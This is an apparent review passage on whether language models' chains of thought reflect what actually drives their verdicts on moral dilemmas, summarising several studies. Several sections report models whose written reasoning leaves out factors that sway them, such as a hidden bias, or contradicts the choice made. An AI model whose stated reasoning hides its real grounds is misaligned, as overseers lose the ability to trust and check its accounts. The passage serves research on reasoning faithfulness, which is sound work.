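|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.23 |

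Samway and colleagues found a clear shift toward consequentialist reasons from chains of thought to post-hoc explanations. They write that chains of thought tend to favor deontological principles, but the chains were almost evenly balanced between the two kinds of reason. If every reason falls into one of the two classes, the chains' average score of 0.05 means that about 53% of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with about 62% in the explanations. Deontological reasons were the majority in the chains of thought only when the dilemmas varied gender or social status.

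All the models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, so that counting lives could settle the dilemma, than when the groups were equal. More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, cited outcomes more often than less capable ones when the groups were unequal and duties more often when they were equal. These two trends roughly cancel out, so there was no significant overall relationship between capability and the kind of reason given (*r* = −0.23, *p* = 0.22).

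### Deontological reasons for saving more people

Reasoning before answering also made the models favor the larger group more when the groups differed in size. Their average score for saving it rose from 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 means always saving it. This happened even though they gave a smaller share of consequentialist reasons.

These results are compatible partly because they cover different cases. The score leaves out dilemmas with groups of equal size, but the measure of reasons includes them. When the choice is between one girl and one elderly woman, a model can write at length about equality without saving fewer people.

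How the reasoning is classified also matters. Samway and colleagues count egalitarianism as deontological, but utilitarians also believe that everyone's life counts equally. A model might reason that nobody matters more because of their age or job, so the car should save five people instead of one. Models that cited egalitarianism more often also saved the larger group more often.

As with the matched pairs, some of the rise may just be because the models chose less randomly. Models with higher scores were also less likely to change their answer when the two options swapped places.

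Across the six pairs of standard and reasoning models, the standard models' chains of thought leaned slightly toward deontological reasons, with an average score of −0.08, while the reasoning models' traces leaned slightly toward consequentialist ones, averaging 0.09. The score rose in every pair except DeepSeek R1's, and the overall difference is narrowly significant (*p* = 0.041). The share of consequentialist reasons rose modestly, from about 46% to 54%. Many of the reasoning models' reasons were still deontological, even though these models nearly always saved the larger group.

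Individual reasoning traces can be a poor guide to the model's choice. In one dilemma, the car could save either five men or five homeless people. The model wrote that a random choice would be the least biased, but that it might be slightly better to save the group with "potentially higher social standing." It then chose to save the homeless people. The classifier, which saw only the reasoning, listed saving the underprivileged among the model's reasons, although the model had written the opposite.

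Across models, the reasons given before the verdict were a better predictor of how often a model saved the larger group than the explanations given afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that chains of thought reveal more about how a model decides than later explanations do, but acknowledge that they can't establish causation. A model that is good at processing numbers might mention them in its reasoning and also save the larger group, even if mentioning them made no difference to its choice.

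### Kohlberg's stages and the chosen action

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified models' reasons using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages describe why someone thinks an action is right, from fear of punishment to universal principles. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas: the trolley problem, an overloaded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food, a broken promise, and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife.

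The researchers asked each model for a direct response, for step-by-step reasoning, and for a response as a moral philosopher, three times each. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of the roughly 700 responses.

| Stage | Typical reason for an action | Models' responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
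| 3 | Meeting other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Following laws and social rules | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and agreements that justify the rules | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | about 5% |

The models' reasons were mostly at Stages 5 and 6, which are rare in people. The reported 10% at Stage 4 is doubtful, because another breakdown in the paper shows Stage 4 responses from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each. That would put the overall Stage 4 share below 2% and make the share at Stages 5 and 6 even higher. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The average stage was 5.20 for direct responses and 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning, and the differences between the three prompts were not statistically significant.

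The dilemma predicted the models' choices much better than the stage of their reasons did. Models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise cases, and nearly always followed it in the doctor case. The lifeboat and Heinz cases were in between. The average stage was almost the same in the stolen food case (5.28) as in the doctor case (5.32), although the models made opposite choices. Most models also did not break rules steadily more often when their reasons were at Stage 6 instead of Stage 5.

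Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism." They think training on human preferences has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, pair high-stage reasons with low-stage actions.

But several good arguments can support the same act. A model could justify pulling the lever by the number of lives saved, by the equal worth of each person, or by the doctrine of double effect. If all three lead to the same verdict, it doesn't matter much which one the model writes down. That could also be why the framework labels in Madur's study changed more often than the verdicts. And if models reasoned well about the facts, they would probably choose different actions in different dilemmas.

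Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than actions, so it is also hard to say what a low-stage action would be. Someone reasoning at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. Kasat and colleagues expect principled reasoning to go with breaking rules, but a doctor may keep the rule against lying because she respects the patient, which is also a principled reason.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence can't establish what happens inside the models. They also note that preference training rewards answers resembling Stages 5 and 6, and that the models assigning the stages had also received this training. The same results could come from a model whose reasons are empty or from one with several sound reasons. Distinguishing between them requires interfering with the reasoning.

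### Changing the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes

One test is to cut the reasoning short and force an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the missing part probably didn't matter. Another test is to edit or replace the reasoning. If a model approves of pushing a man off a footbridge after writing that five lives outweigh one, a researcher can swap in an argument about the man's rights and see whether the model still approves.

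A third test changes the dilemma rather than the trace. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the facts that a model called decisive and checking whether its behavior changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose a model refuses to push the man and gives his lack of consent as the reason. If it still refuses when he has consented, his lack of consent wasn't decisive by itself.

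Researchers were slow to apply tests like these to moral questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on language models' moral competence, collected up to July 2025. Almost half had models justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the verdicts were really based on those justifications.

*MoReBench* tests whether written reasoning drives the verdict. Experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions in 30 dilemmas. The researchers first recorded which action each of three models chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the same action or the other one, and recorded the choice again. The results are averages over five trials.

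| Model | Choice changed after an argument for the other action | Choice changed after an argument for the same action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (probably Qwen3-30B) | 84.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

The second model is GPT-5-mini in the paper's table but a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in its text. The text is probably right, because it describes all three models as open, and OpenAI doesn't let users replace GPT-5-mini's reasoning.

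The last column is a noise floor, since it includes changes caused by chance or by the experts' style. Subtracting it leaves an effect of about 79 to 83 percentage points for all three models. Text inserted in place of the reasoning can therefore easily change the verdict, and the researchers conclude that chains of thought are "likely faithful" in this setting.

That claim is too strong. The experts had argued for a particular action, so the models may have adopted their conclusion without following the argument. A better test would remove every statement of the conclusion and leave only the considerations. Another would use a trace that argues for one action and then endorses the other, to show whether the models' verdicts follow the arguments or the final endorsement.

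The swap also doesn't show where a model's own reasoning comes from. A model already inclined to pull the lever may write an argument for pulling it. Replacing that argument could reverse the verdict even though the inclination determined both the argument and the verdict in the original run. Both actions were also defensible in all 30 dilemmas. Swapped reasoning might be much less likely to make a model endorse pushing someone off a bridge.

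*Principled Under Pressure* provides evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. Compared with a non-moral control task, thinking about what was at stake lowered Llama-3.1's likelihood of breaking a moral norm by 35 percentage points. The difference was 7.7 points for OLMo-3, which finished its reasoning within the 512-token limit only 8% of the time.

Just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect on OLMo-3, although the estimate is imprecise (18% to 64%). Part of what looks like deliberation may therefore be a reminder of the norm. The rest of the reasoning seems to add something, but the experiment doesn't show which steps matter. Later steps may often matter little, since the models in *Think Before You Lie* settled on their answers early.

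Written reasoning can also affect the verdict while leaving out other factors that affect it. Suppose a model favors doctors over homeless people but writes only about who is more likely to survive. Replacing the trace might change its choice, but the original trace would not reveal the bias to a reader. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models in general, cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but left key factors out of their reasoning.

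One way to look for such omissions is to add a cue to the prompt that might sway the model and check whether the trace mentions it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) applies this test to decisions about which group of patients to save. Sometimes the cue moved the choice in the opposite direction from the one intended. In those cases, the traces typically included explicit reasoning about fairness or discrimination, as if the model were correcting for a bias it had noticed. The researchers treat the traces only as a diagnostic, since a model could write about fairness even if that reasoning didn't change its choice.

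Checking whether the reasoning is coherent is easier than checking whether it drives the verdict, but reveals less. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each shift from one ethical framework to another within a reasoning trace was logically justified. A model could pass this test by writing a coherent argument for a verdict it had already reached.

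### What to measure besides the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues think researchers rely too much on verdicts. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 68 tested models' verdicts, and 52 scored models against a reference answer, such as the judgments of experts or online workers.

Snoswell and colleagues first object that the test cases already identify the moral question and most of the relevant facts for the model. A trolley problem states who will die under each option and leaves out nearly everything else. A model that acts for someone in the real world would first have to notice that a situation raises a moral question. For example, an assistant that manages a clinic's email might have to realize that a routine request to reword a letter would mislead a patient about a risk. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that made a model pick out the morally relevant facts from unfiltered information,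 and only three that tested whether a model recognized when it needed to know more.

The second objection is that many moral questions have no agreed answer to score against, and combining people's judgments doesn't reliably produce one. Suppose three people rank who should get the only dose of a drug. One ranks a child first, then a nurse, then a teacher. Another ranks the nurse first, then the teacher, then the child. The third ranks the teacher first, then the child, then the nurse. Two of the three prefer the child to the nurse, two prefer the nurse to the teacher, and two prefer the teacher to the child. A model that agreed with the majority about every pair would have no consistent view of who should get the drug.

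Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it is reasonable. They say its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Its justifications should also give its actual grounds for the verdict, because otherwise those justifications don't help anyone predict what it will do next. They also want models to adapt, within reasonable limits, to the moral outlook of the people they serve.

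This would change how one judges a model that approves of pushing the man only after reasoning. Some philosophers defend the push, so the verdict might be within the acceptable range even though most people reject it. But a model that recommends the push under one wording and calls it impermissible under another, as o3 often did in Himmelreich's experiments, would be inconsistent whichever answer is right.

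Human verdicts would still help decide what is acceptable. Snoswell and colleagues allow that extreme cases may have a correct answer, and nearly everyone's horror at the surgeon who kills a patient for his organs is good evidence that this case has one. But someone has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and the footbridge case is close to the boundary.

*MoReBench* puts part of this proposal into practice. Experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, such as whether the response considers the patients who will rely on a system, and weighted them by importance. To check that the criteria didn't favor one verdict, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite actions in the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

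On average, the traces of the 14 reasoning models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results on mathematics and coding tests, with correlations between about −0.25 and 0.22. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that models that reason better about mathematics also reason better about morality.

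Longer traces have more chances to meet the criteria, which may be why smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones from the same company. The researchers also report scores divided by the number of characters to adjust for length, but this can penalize a model for considering a hard case thoroughly.
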